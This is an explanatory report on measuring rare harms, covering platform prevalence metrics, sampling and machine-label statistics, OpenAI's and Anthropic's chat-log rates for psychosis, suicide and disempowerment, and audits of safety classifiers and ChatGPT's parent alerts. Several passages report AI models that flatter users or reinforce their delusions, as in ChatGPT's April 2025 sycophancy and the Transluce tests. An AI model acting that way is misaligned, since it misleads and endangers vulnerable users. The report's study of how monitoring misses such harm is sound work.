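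Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess YouTube's metric. Barnett (2021) reports in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* that YouTube sorts views into four risk groups, plus a fifth for videos without a score. It samples each group separately, and people label the sampled videos.

Barnett worked through a hypothetical day with 4,000 labels and a true rate of 0.20%. The lowest-risk group contained 80% of views and received 52.5% of the labels, while the highest-risk 1% of views received 6.4% of the labels. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points, and a simple random sample would have needed about 6,900 labels to match it. The margin of error for one day is about ±0.11 points, more than half the rate. Averaging over a quarter reduces it to about ±0.01 points, the margin YouTube published with its estimate of 0.18% for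 early 2021.

Barnett called the method statistically sound, but did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions and had no access to the underlying data. The assessment's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, but that figure is the margin of error. The published margin covers only random sampling error. The rate may also fall simply because YouTube judges fewer videos to be violations, as the NZ Herald pointed out in 2021, and YouTube reports that stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the rate in 2025.

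Meta, Facebook's parent company, hired the accounting firm EY to assess its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY found them "fairly stated" under the specified criteria, according to the report Meta (2022) published. This is evidence that Meta followed its own method, but not that its rules cover the harm people care about.

### Meta's policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta stopped searching proactively for many less serious violations and relied more on user reports. It also required more confidence before removing content, having estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell by half, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Someone looking only at removals might have concluded that Facebook had become much safer.

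Prevalence hardly moved for most kinds of violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% of views, up from 0.06–0.07%. The advocacy group SMEX argues that prevalence probably understates less serious violations now that Meta enforces its rules less. But a sample of views includes content that nobody detected, so weaker enforcement alone would not cause an understatement. Prevalence would understate these violations if Meta defined them more narrowly, and Meta did loosen some of its rules on hateful speech in January 2025.

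Prevalence can also hide harm that falls on a small group. According to a count reported by Ynet, hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change. Some of the increase may reflect more political commenting overall, but even a real fourfold rise on that scale would not show up in an average over all of Facebook's views. A company that published only one overall rate could also overlook growing danger among its teenage users.

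The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook show how much prevalence depends on labelling. Meta explains the changes in these figures in the first-quarter report and in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
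|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Efforts to reduce mistakes, then largely new reviewer training and workflows |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured rate tripled in a year and a half, but part of the rise came from reviewers labelling the samples differently. In March 2026 Meta also said its next reports would reflect its use of AI to measure prevalence, so the last increase may include another labelling change. Labelling the same sample with both the old and new methods would show how much of the rise was real.

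### The cost of finding rare cases

For a rare condition with prevalence p, a simple random sample of n conversations has a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √(p/n). Setting the margin to a fifth of p gives:

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² / p ≈ 96 / p

The sample must therefore be large enough to contain about 96 true cases. At a prevalence of 0.15%, that takes about 64,000 labels, or roughly a year of full-time work for one reviewer who spends two minutes on each conversation. At a prevalence of 0.01%, it takes about 960,000 labels.

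A classifier can reduce the number of conversations reviewers need to label. In the million-conversation example, it flagged about 2,200 conversations, of which 1,200 were true cases, and missed another 300 true cases. If reviewers sample the flagged and unflagged conversations separately, the most efficient split is about 860 flagged and 13,600 unflagged. This gives the same margin of error with less than a quarter of the labels. By Pinterest's planning formula, a company that sampled this way every day could reliably detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of about 15%.

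Finding missed cases still takes many labels. Only 0.03% of the unflagged conversations are true cases, so labeling 13,600 of them would find about four. A count that small is consistent with anywhere from 80 to 750 missed cases in the full million, which puts the classifier's sensitivity between 61% and 94%. Finding ten missed cases takes about 33,000 labels and still leaves sensitivity between 68% and 89%, even if reviewers have confirmed every correct flag. Estimating the number of missed cases to within 20% would take about 320,000 labels.

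Sampling by score helps reviewers find missed cases just below the threshold, but not conversations in coded language that the classifier scores near zero. Reviewers might find some of those by using a second score from an independent model.

### Combining human and machine labels

Machine labels are cheap enough to cover far more traffic, but they contain errors. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses them to measure prevalence in about 100 product experiments a day. The system groups content by machine score, estimates from the platform-wide sample what share of each group belongs to a category, and applies those shares to each experiment's traffic. This assumes that the relationship between scores and shares, called the calibration curve, is stable.

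One experiment removed content with high scores. When the language model labelled each arm directly, estimated prevalence was 3.61% without the filter and 2.91% with it. The cheaper method gave 3.81% and 2.78%, a drop almost 50% larger. Chance may explain some of the gap, but filtering by score can also alter the curve. Across roughly 300 audits, the cheaper method's 95% interval contained the language model's estimate 92% of the time. The audits cannot reveal errors in the language model's labels, because both methods share those errors.

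Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a human-labelled sample to measure and remove the machine's bias. With each label written as 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case, the estimate is:

prevalence = machine's rate on all traffic + average of (human label − machine label) in the human-labelled sample

In the million-conversation example, the machine flags 0.22% of conversations. In the sample, each false flag counts as −1 and each missed case as +1. False flags make up about 0.10% of conversations and missed cases 0.03%, so the average is about −0.07%. Adding this to 0.22% gives a corrected prevalence of 0.15%.

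The prediction-powered estimate is right on average, however poor the machine judge is, as long as people correctly label a random sample of the same traffic. A worse judge makes the interval wider. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a machine judge's biases may cancel if a company only wants to measure a change. They cancel only if they stay the same before and after. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that condition if people label a new sample in each period. People could also label a sample at each reply depth, which would remove the false trend that Yue and Vance found in Claude Haiku's labels.

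For rare harms, the basic version saves few human labels. It would still need about 55,000 for a margin of 20%, because the classifier and the human reviewers disagree on 0.13% of conversations, nearly as many as the 0.15% that are true cases. Counting each flag as 0.55 of a case, based on the classifier's positive predictive value, reduces the number to about 36,000. Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately reduces it to the roughly 14,400 calculated above. With a much better classifier, one that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged only 0.02% of harmless conversations, about 15,000 human labels on randomly sampled conversations would be enough.

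### Reading private conversations

Pinterest mostly samples material that users posted for others to see. Dobi and colleagues say that the labeller receives content and metadata but not users' identities, and that Pinterest restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. Leaving out account names protects chat users less, because their messages may include their own names, workplaces and diagnoses.

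To find ten missed cases, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged private conversations, nearly all of them from people who showed no sign of the danger. A language model could do most of the reading, and software could strip out names first. But people would still have to read a random sample to correct the model's errors, and heavy redaction might remove details that a clinician needs. Deleting the text soon afterwards would protect users, but the company could no longer relabel old conversations when its definitions change.

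A company could ask for consent or let users opt out, but the sample would then be less representative. Suppose a fifth of users opt out, and prevalence is 0.30% among them and 0.15% among everyone else. The true overall prevalence is 0.18%, but the estimate from the sample will be 0.15% no matter how many conversations reviewers label.

Pinterest uses its measurement labels only to calculate aggregate figures, not to act on individual posts or users. If an AI company followed the same rule, a reviewer could read that a user was about to attempt suicide and have to do nothing. If the company intervened instead, the measurement programme would become a way of monitoring individuals, and users who knew about it might stop writing openly about suicide.

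## What OpenAI and Anthropic report from their own chat logs

OpenAI and Anthropic have each searched samples of their users' conversations for signs of psychological trouble and published how often they found them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common three conditions were among ChatGPT users at one point in time. In January 2026, Anthropic published figures for one week of conversations with Claude, along with a trend over 14 months.

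### OpenAI's weekly rates

For each condition, OpenAI gave one rate for users and another for messages:

| Condition | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened) | 0.03% (potentially heightened) |

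Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user rates into numbers of people. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, 0.07% is 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Adding the three groups would overstate the total because some users show signs of more than one condition.

The message rates are lower than the user rates because even a user in serious trouble mostly writes about other things. If 10,000 users each sent 50 messages in a week, then at OpenAI's rates for psychosis or mania, seven users and 50 of the 500,000 messages would show possible signs. On average, each of those seven users would show signs in about seven of their 50 messages.

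The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI used different definitions for the user rate and the message rate. The user rate includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI gives no user rate for the broader definition, so the number of people who mention suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in a week could be well above 1.2 million.

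A user rate also depends on how much people use the product. Suppose someone at risk reveals it in one conversation out of 20. The chance that they reveal it at least once in a week is 23% if they have five conversations and 64% if they have 20. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and in more varied ways than before, and that its user base has become more international and diverse. Heavier use could raise the weekly rate, and an influx of people who only want translations could lower it, without any change in anyone's risk.

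### Unknown error rates

OpenAI describes its detection as a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). It accepts some false flags in order to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. The announcement gives no error rates, confidence intervals or sample size for the prevalence figures, so the number of false flags is unknown. According to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the company's safety systems team analysed a statistical sample of conversations, so the estimates also carry sampling error. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected the estimates for false flags and missed cases.

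If 0.07% is simply the share of users whom the system flagged, the Rogan–Gladen correction shows how much depends on the missing error rates:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Users with signs of psychosis or mania | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.14% | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 100% | 0.09% | 700,000 |
| 80% | 99.97% | 0.05% | 400,000 |
| 80% | 99.94% | 0.01% | 100,000 |

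All four rows are compatible with the published figure, yet they differ by a factor of eleven. The last row requires only six false flags for every 10,000 healthy users, each of whom may have sent dozens of messages that week. OpenAI concedes that small differences in measurement can have a significant impact on the numbers, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change.

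The only figure on human agreement comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who rated more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies in serious mental-health situations for OpenAI. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI itself calls "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved of half, and 68% of the time if each approved of 80%. The announcement has no figure for how often clinicians reading a conversation would agree that the user shows signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, which is the agreement that matters for the prevalence figures.

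### Surveys of suicidal thoughts

Population surveys give far higher numbers. Platformer, citing the American advocacy group National Alliance on Mental Illness, reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the gap does not show that ChatGPT's users are unusually safe or that OpenAI's system misses nearly everyone at risk.

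Much of the gap arises because the survey covers a year and OpenAI's figure covers a week. If each young American who reported such thoughts in the survey had them in only one week of the year, about 0.24% of the age group would have them in an average week. If the thoughts recurred in ten weeks of the year, the weekly figure would be about 2.4%. OpenAI's weekly rate can't be converted to a yearly one unless the company reports how many of the same people reappear from week to week. A steady 1.2 million users a week could mean 1.2 million people over the year if they were always the same people, or tens of millions if most were different.

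The survey also counts serious thoughts, whereas OpenAI's user rate counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, which are rarer. Everyone in the survey is asked the question, but OpenAI can detect these signs only when users bring the subject up. The survey figure covers one age group in one country, while ChatGPT has users of many ages around the world. A fairer comparison would be to ask a sample of ChatGPT users, with their consent, the survey's question about the past week and then check how OpenAI's system classified their conversations.

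### The fall in undesired responses

OpenAI's announcement leads with a more favorable figure, a fall of 65% to 80% in responses that do not fully comply with its guidelines. This figure measures how ChatGPT behaves in difficult conversations, regardless of how many there are. Suppose ChatGPT answers 10% of 1,000 suicidal conversations badly. If that share falls by 65%, to 3.5%, while the number of conversations triples, the number answered badly rises from 100 to 105.

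OpenAI reports three kinds of evidence for the improvement:

| | Fall in undesired responses, recent traffic | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Compliant responses, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The first and last columns compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. Because the baselines differ, the columns cannot confirm the size of one another's changes, although all the changes are in the same direction. The test conversations were deliberately hard, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI gives the percentage fall but not the starting rate, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT used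 to mishandle one in five such conversations or one in 500.

Outside tests support the direction of the change. The MIT Media Lab, which had earlier studied heavy ChatGPT users with OpenAI, found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental-health crises. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published a much larger comparison of 77 model variants from eight developers, using 157 simulated users. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models.

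Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, so a change in real users cannot explain the difference. However, many of those simulated users are difficult edge cases, so the percentages don't measure how often real conversations go wrong. Transluce also tested the older models only through the developer API, because the consumer apps no longer offer them.

### A measurement without a baseline

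Ideally, a company that claims to have fixed a problem would show how common it was before. ChatGPT became markedly sycophantic in April 2025, agreeing with and flattering its users too readily. OpenAI took the sample for its prevalence figures after releasing GPT-5 that August, and it published no equivalent rates for the spring.

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, has called for comparable historical data. He published an opinion article in the New York Times the day after OpenAI's announcement. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his earlier warning that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". One-off figures allow this kind of selective publishing. If the rates had risen since the spring, OpenAI could have published only the improvement in its responses, and nobody outside the company would have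 known about the rise.

OpenAI may not have had a baseline ready. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for an article republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. It found that the company's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress. However, the Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems were already flagging messages for self-harm. If the company has kept scores or conversations from that period, it could estimate earlier rates with its current method, as the CDC did when it applied its 2022 definition of a suicide attempt to visits from 2021.

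OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools will evolve. Scoring the same sample of conversations with the old and new tools would solve much of the problem, but OpenAI does not promise to do this in its announcement. ChatGPT itself was also changing. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend, and by mid-October OpenAI had decided to let people choose ChatGPT's personality. The 0.15% figure for emotional attachment may therefore describe a cooler assistant than the one people used that winter. A later rise in the figure could come from the warmer personalities, new users or a revised definition of attachment.

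Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a second set of these rates, and Anthropic does not appear to have repeated its study. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Rates for teenagers alone would not update the earlier ones, which cover users of all ages.

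### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each outcome. For example, Claude creates severe potential for "reality distortion" when it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

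The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of distortion and for four "amplifying factors", including the user's vulnerability. Software grouped descriptions of similar conversations and summarized each group, so that researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

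Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

The severity cut-off affects both the measured rate of each kind of problem and how the kinds rank. Action distortion, in which people hand over personal decisions to Claude, is the rarest kind at the severe level and the most common at the moderate level. Counting moderate cases along with severe ones raises its rate more than fiftyfold.

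The rates also vary greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the sample, so the average across all subjects depends heavily on how much of Claude's use is for software.

Evidence of actual harm was much rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since many people would not return to the chat to report what happened.

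### How well Claude rated the conversations

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published uncertainty intervals and a validation. The 95% interval for the 0.048% figure runs from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it covers only sampling error. Errors in Claude's ratings could matter far more, and Anthropic checked them on only a small sample. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. Opus matched 260 exactly, differed by one level on 77 and by more than one on 13.

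Sharma and colleagues emphasise that 96% of the ratings fell within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation the human had not rated severe. One-level errors also matter a good deal for the trend, which counts moderate and severe cases together, because each mild conversation that Opus rates as moderate adds a case.

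Even a low false-positive rate could greatly inflate the severe rates. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first filter, there would be about 1,100 errors. A check of fifty conversations is too small to rule out a 1% error rate. The fifty also came from conversations that users had chosen to rate, with severe cases deliberately over-represented, so error rates in ordinary traffic may differ.

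The first filter errs in the other direction, by missing cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe distortion or an amplifying factor. Correcting for this would raise the combined rate by about 14%. The test treated Opus's ratings as ground truth, so it could not reveal cases that both models miss. Because both are Claude models, they may well miss the same cases. Sharma and colleagues caution against reading their results as high-precision estimates.

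### The rise in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so it could not sample earlier weeks. It keeps conversations longer when the user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the text with the company. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 563,612 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply from about June 2025. The share with amplifying factors also rose, and the share with moderate vulnerability reached about 4% by the end.

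The same models, with the same instructions, scored every month's conversations, so a classifier update cannot explain the rise. Their error rates could still have changed. The instructions direct Opus to consider repeated incidents and their cumulative effect, so if conversations grew longer, it would have had more material in which to identify a pattern, correctly or mistakenly.

A shift in subject matter explains at most part of the rise. Software's share of the rated conversations fell while the share of the six riskiest subjects grew, which alone would raise the average. But the rates also rose within those six subjects. The categories are broad, so conversations within them could have changed too, for example from gift ideas to painful break-ups under "personal relationships". To explain the rise, though, such changes would have had to happen in several subjects at once.

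Another possible explanation is that users began rating different kinds of conversations. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about broken code, so emotional conversations could make up more of those rated. The thumbs-up share, which gives a rough test of this, rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the only change had been fewer complaints about conversations with no sign of distortion, the share with distortion would have grown by about a tenth over the year. From May to October 2025, when the rise in distortion was steepest, the thumbs-up share rose only from 81.5% to 83.7%, which would account for growth of about 3%. The drop in complaints therefore seems too small to explain a sharp increase.

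The raters may have changed in other ways that this test would miss. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential than to others. If people who value Claude as a confidant began rating their conversations more often, the sample would have included more of those conversations even if such conversations were no more common on Claude as a whole.

New models are one possible cause of the sharp rise, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 just before it, in May 2025. Transluce found that Opus 4 was among the models that often reinforced delusions, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish that Opus 4 was worse than the Claude models it replaced. Two facts suggest that the new models aren't the whole explanation. The rise took several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden increase. Anthropic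 also says that sycophancy, the most common route to reality distortion in the study, has been declining from one generation of its models to the next.

Users could also have become more open. Vulnerability rose the most of the amplifying factors, and it describes the person's circumstances more than Claude's replies. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives became steadily harder over the year, and suggest that users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude or that more vulnerable people may have begun to rate conversations. More sympathetic replies from the model could encourage both, so the effects of changes in users and in the model are hard to separate even in principle.

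Sharma and colleagues also correlated each subject's monthly share of conversations with its monthly rate of distortion potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software. Over the same 14 months, mental health's share rose and software's fell, while distortion potential became more common overall. These trends alone could produce the correlations, so the analysis adds little. Tran and colleagues found the same problem in studies of suicide searches.

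Distortion potential most likely became more common in the conversations people rated, through some mix of new models, new users and new habits. It is unknown whether it became more common across all Claude traffic. To find out, Anthropic could score another random week of ordinary traffic with the version of Opus used for December 2025, and have several people label a sample from both weeks.

### The case for publishing imperfect estimates

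The companies argue that rough figures are better than none. OpenAI calls its rates its best current estimates and expects such measurements to remain useful for tracking its direction, even if they are not strictly comparable with one another. Anthropic writes that it can address these patterns only if it can measure them. Before these publications, outsiders had lawsuits, news stories and public collections of shared chats, but these couldn't show whether signs of psychosis appeared among one user in 100 or one in 100,000. Despite uncertainty about errors, OpenAI's figures make a rate of one in 100 very unlikely.

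Sharma and colleagues also published the instructions they gave Claude, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own logs. OpenAI's announcement only outlines its definitions. Anthropic reported a rising trend and found that users prefer potentially distorting conversations. These results are unflattering to the company, which is some evidence against the selective disclosure that Adler fears, at least in this case.

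Studies by outside researchers with access to the companies' data would be stronger evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often analyze their data to answer their own questions, and it has let three external research institutions design and run studies on Claude usage data with the same kind of privacy-preserving tool. Transluce has released a dataset, based on information from OpenAI and Anthropic, that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. An outside group with similar access could ask for the numbers that OpenAI left out of its announcement, starting with how many of its flags are false.

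## Audits of what safety systems miss

A count of flags leaves out every case the classifier missed, so someone has to look for them separately. In 2026, the company behind Ash, a mental-health chatbot, searched 20,000 real conversations for signs of risk that its classifier had not flagged. The same year, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had testers pose as teenagers in crisis to see whether ChatGPT would alert a parent.

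### How the Ash audit worked

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used random samples of 10,000 Ash sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, was largely auditing itself, since it employs four of the paper's six authors.

Ash has two separate protections. The model that writes its replies can give the user a crisis line, such as the American 988 number, and a safety classifier reads the user's messages. In the classifier, a fast model flags messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks those messages for false alarms. If the slower model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

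To find what the classifier had missed, the researchers gave every session to another language model, which they call the judge. It was used to assess whether the session showed a risk of suicide or self-harm, with summaries of the user's earlier sessions as background. Because a language model's output can vary between runs, the researchers ran the judge four times on each full session. Two clinical psychologists then read the sessions that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. The two agreed on 97% of these sessions, and a third psychologist settled the rest.

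| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs needed for the judge to flag a session | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, sessions the classifier also flagged | 300 | 156 |
| Sessions the psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Sessions in which they confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed sessions without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

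### Why the judge's rate fell

The judge flagged 5.76% of sessions in September and 2.24% in December. Between those months, the researchers raised the threshold for flagging a session from one yes in four runs to three yeses, so the drop does not by itself show that risk among Ash's users fell.

The effect of that change depends on how clear a session is. If the four runs are independent, the chances of a flag are:

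| Chance that a single run flags the session | Flagged under the September rule | Flagged under the December rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (a clear case) | almost 100% | 99% |
| 30% (an ambiguous case) | 76% | 8% |
| 2% (a harmless session) | 8% | almost 0% |

The stricter rule keeps nearly all the clear cases and drops most of the others. Consistent with this, the psychologists confirmed risk in 16% of the sessions they read in September and 51% of those they read in December.

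The number of confirmed misses fell from 45 to 35, but the stricter rule would have lowered it even if nothing else had changed, so real risk could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The researchers also ran the judge four times on the September sessions, so they could easily make a fairer comparison by counting how many of those sessions received at least three flags. The paper does not give that number.

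### How many cases the classifier missed

A first estimate of the classifier's sensitivity in September is 87%, or 300 of 345 cases. This assumes that all 300 sessions flagged by both the classifier and the judge were true cases, and that the only other cases were the 45 that the psychologists confirmed. The same calculation for December gives 82%, or 156 of 191.

But the psychologists did not read the 300 sessions, so nobody knows how many were true cases. If only half were, the classifier caught 150 of 195 true cases, or 77%.

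The sessions that the judge did not flag create a larger uncertainty. There were 9,424 of them in September and 9,776 in December, and the psychologists read none. Even a small share of missed cases among so many sessions would greatly reduce the estimate:

| Share of these sessions that were cases the classifier missed | Sensitivity, September | Sensitivity, December |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 82% |
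| 0.5% | 77% | 65% |
| 1% | 68% | 54% |
| 2% | 56% | 40% |

The share was probably higher in December, when sessions with one or two flags out of four went unread. Correcting Ash's trigger rate for missed cases would give about 50% more cases with a sensitivity of 54% than with 82%.

The judge may well have missed some cases. Its instructions exclude self-harm urges that a user is resisting and has ways of coping with, although the psychologists might count some of those as risk. The instructions also state that the detection system did not flag the session. This was false for hundreds of the sessions and might have made the judge less likely to flag them.

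These figures also leave out any true cases that the classifier caught and the judge missed. Counting them would raise the estimate. Stamatis and colleagues studied only missed cases, so they do not report how many sessions the classifier flagged in total. The paper therefore gives neither a trigger rate for Ash nor the classifier's specificity.

Reading 300 more sessions, fewer than the psychologists read for the audit, would have narrowed the range. If they had picked these at random from the sessions neither tool had flagged and found no risk, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such sessions were missed cases.

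If the psychologists had also read the sessions that only the classifier flagged, they could have made another estimate of the missed cases, using a method epidemiologists call capture–recapture. Suppose they had confirmed 60 such cases in September, and the 300 shared flags were all correct. The judge would then have found 300 of the classifier's 360 true cases, or five in six. If it also found five in six of the cases the classifier missed, the 45 confirmed misses imply that the classifier missed 54 in total, including nine that the judge missed too. The true number would be higher if both tools tend to miss the same people, as they might with people who write indirectly.

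### Missed flags and missed help

Across both months, the psychologists confirmed risk in 80 sessions that the classifier had missed. Ash itself gave the user crisis resources in 77 of them, but a trigger rate based on the classifier would still leave out all 80.

The other three sessions, all from September, involved self-harm without signs of suicidal thoughts:

- One user typed the letters "SH" in the last message and had not mentioned self-harm before. The psychologists agreed that, in context, the letters could mean self-harm.
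- Ash persuaded another user to promise to contact someone, but did not give a hotline number. It gave crisis resources two sessions later.
- A third user talked about wanting to self-harm, and Ash helped the urge pass without mentioning a crisis line. The user had received crisis resources a week earlier, and later left a grateful comment about the conversation.

Stamatis and colleagues describe these as edge cases, which seems fair, although all three meet the paper's definition of a false negative. They report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 sessions the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions. The rate among the remaining 536 is 0.56%, and it would be higher if some of the 456 shared flags were wrong. The researchers call their 0.38% figure a lower bound because most sessions went unread.

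One user had invented a private code for self-harm. Shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts or a scar, and colours showed the level of danger, with black for "intensely thinking of it" and red for "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in symbols and colours, the classifier did not flag the messages. Ash's conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. A flag count would have missed this person even at the most dangerous moment, and training the classifier on the code would not help it detect anyone else.

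### Testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Outside researchers cannot search ChatGPT's logs for cases its safety systems missed, but they can create test cases. In a seeded test, testers decide in advance what danger each conversation will contain, hold the conversations, and count how many the system flags.

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and receive alerts in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations". In August 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and promised to add alerts about eating disorders. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky (2026) asked at the time how long alerts take, how often the system fails to send one, and how many families have linked their accounts.

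Common Sense Media, where Torney works, then ran its own test for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. Every conversation included explicit statements, such as a request for help with a plan to die. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert within an hour, which is OpenAI's target.

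OpenAI objected that the testers had not given the linked accounts enough time to become active, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). A company representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said that checks on the parent's identity can delay the initial link by several hours, but not each alert. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less, and stood by its conclusion.

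The strength of the evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked long enough, which the assessment does not report. If there were 13 and none produced an alert, the system's sensitivity to such conversations is very likely below 21%. If there were only four, it could be as high as 53%, but a system that missed about half of such explicit statements would still be a poor alarm. These limits treat the conversations as independent, although several used the same character. Alerts about eating disorders also became available only on 10 September, partway through the test period, so earlier conversations by those two characters could not have triggered one.

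The testers did receive four alerts on two accounts that they used for longer tests:

| | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | under an hour |

The account received one alert for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic. Dividing these two alerts by all 450 prompts gives 0.4%, but this is the wrong way to calculate a detection rate. Nearly half of the prompts did not call for a crisis resource, and many of the others concerned conditions such as psychosis and depression, for which OpenAI had not announced alerts. One alert may also be enough for a long conversation. A parent could still reasonably complain that neither alert gave the time of the conversation and that no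 further alerts came as the danger continued.

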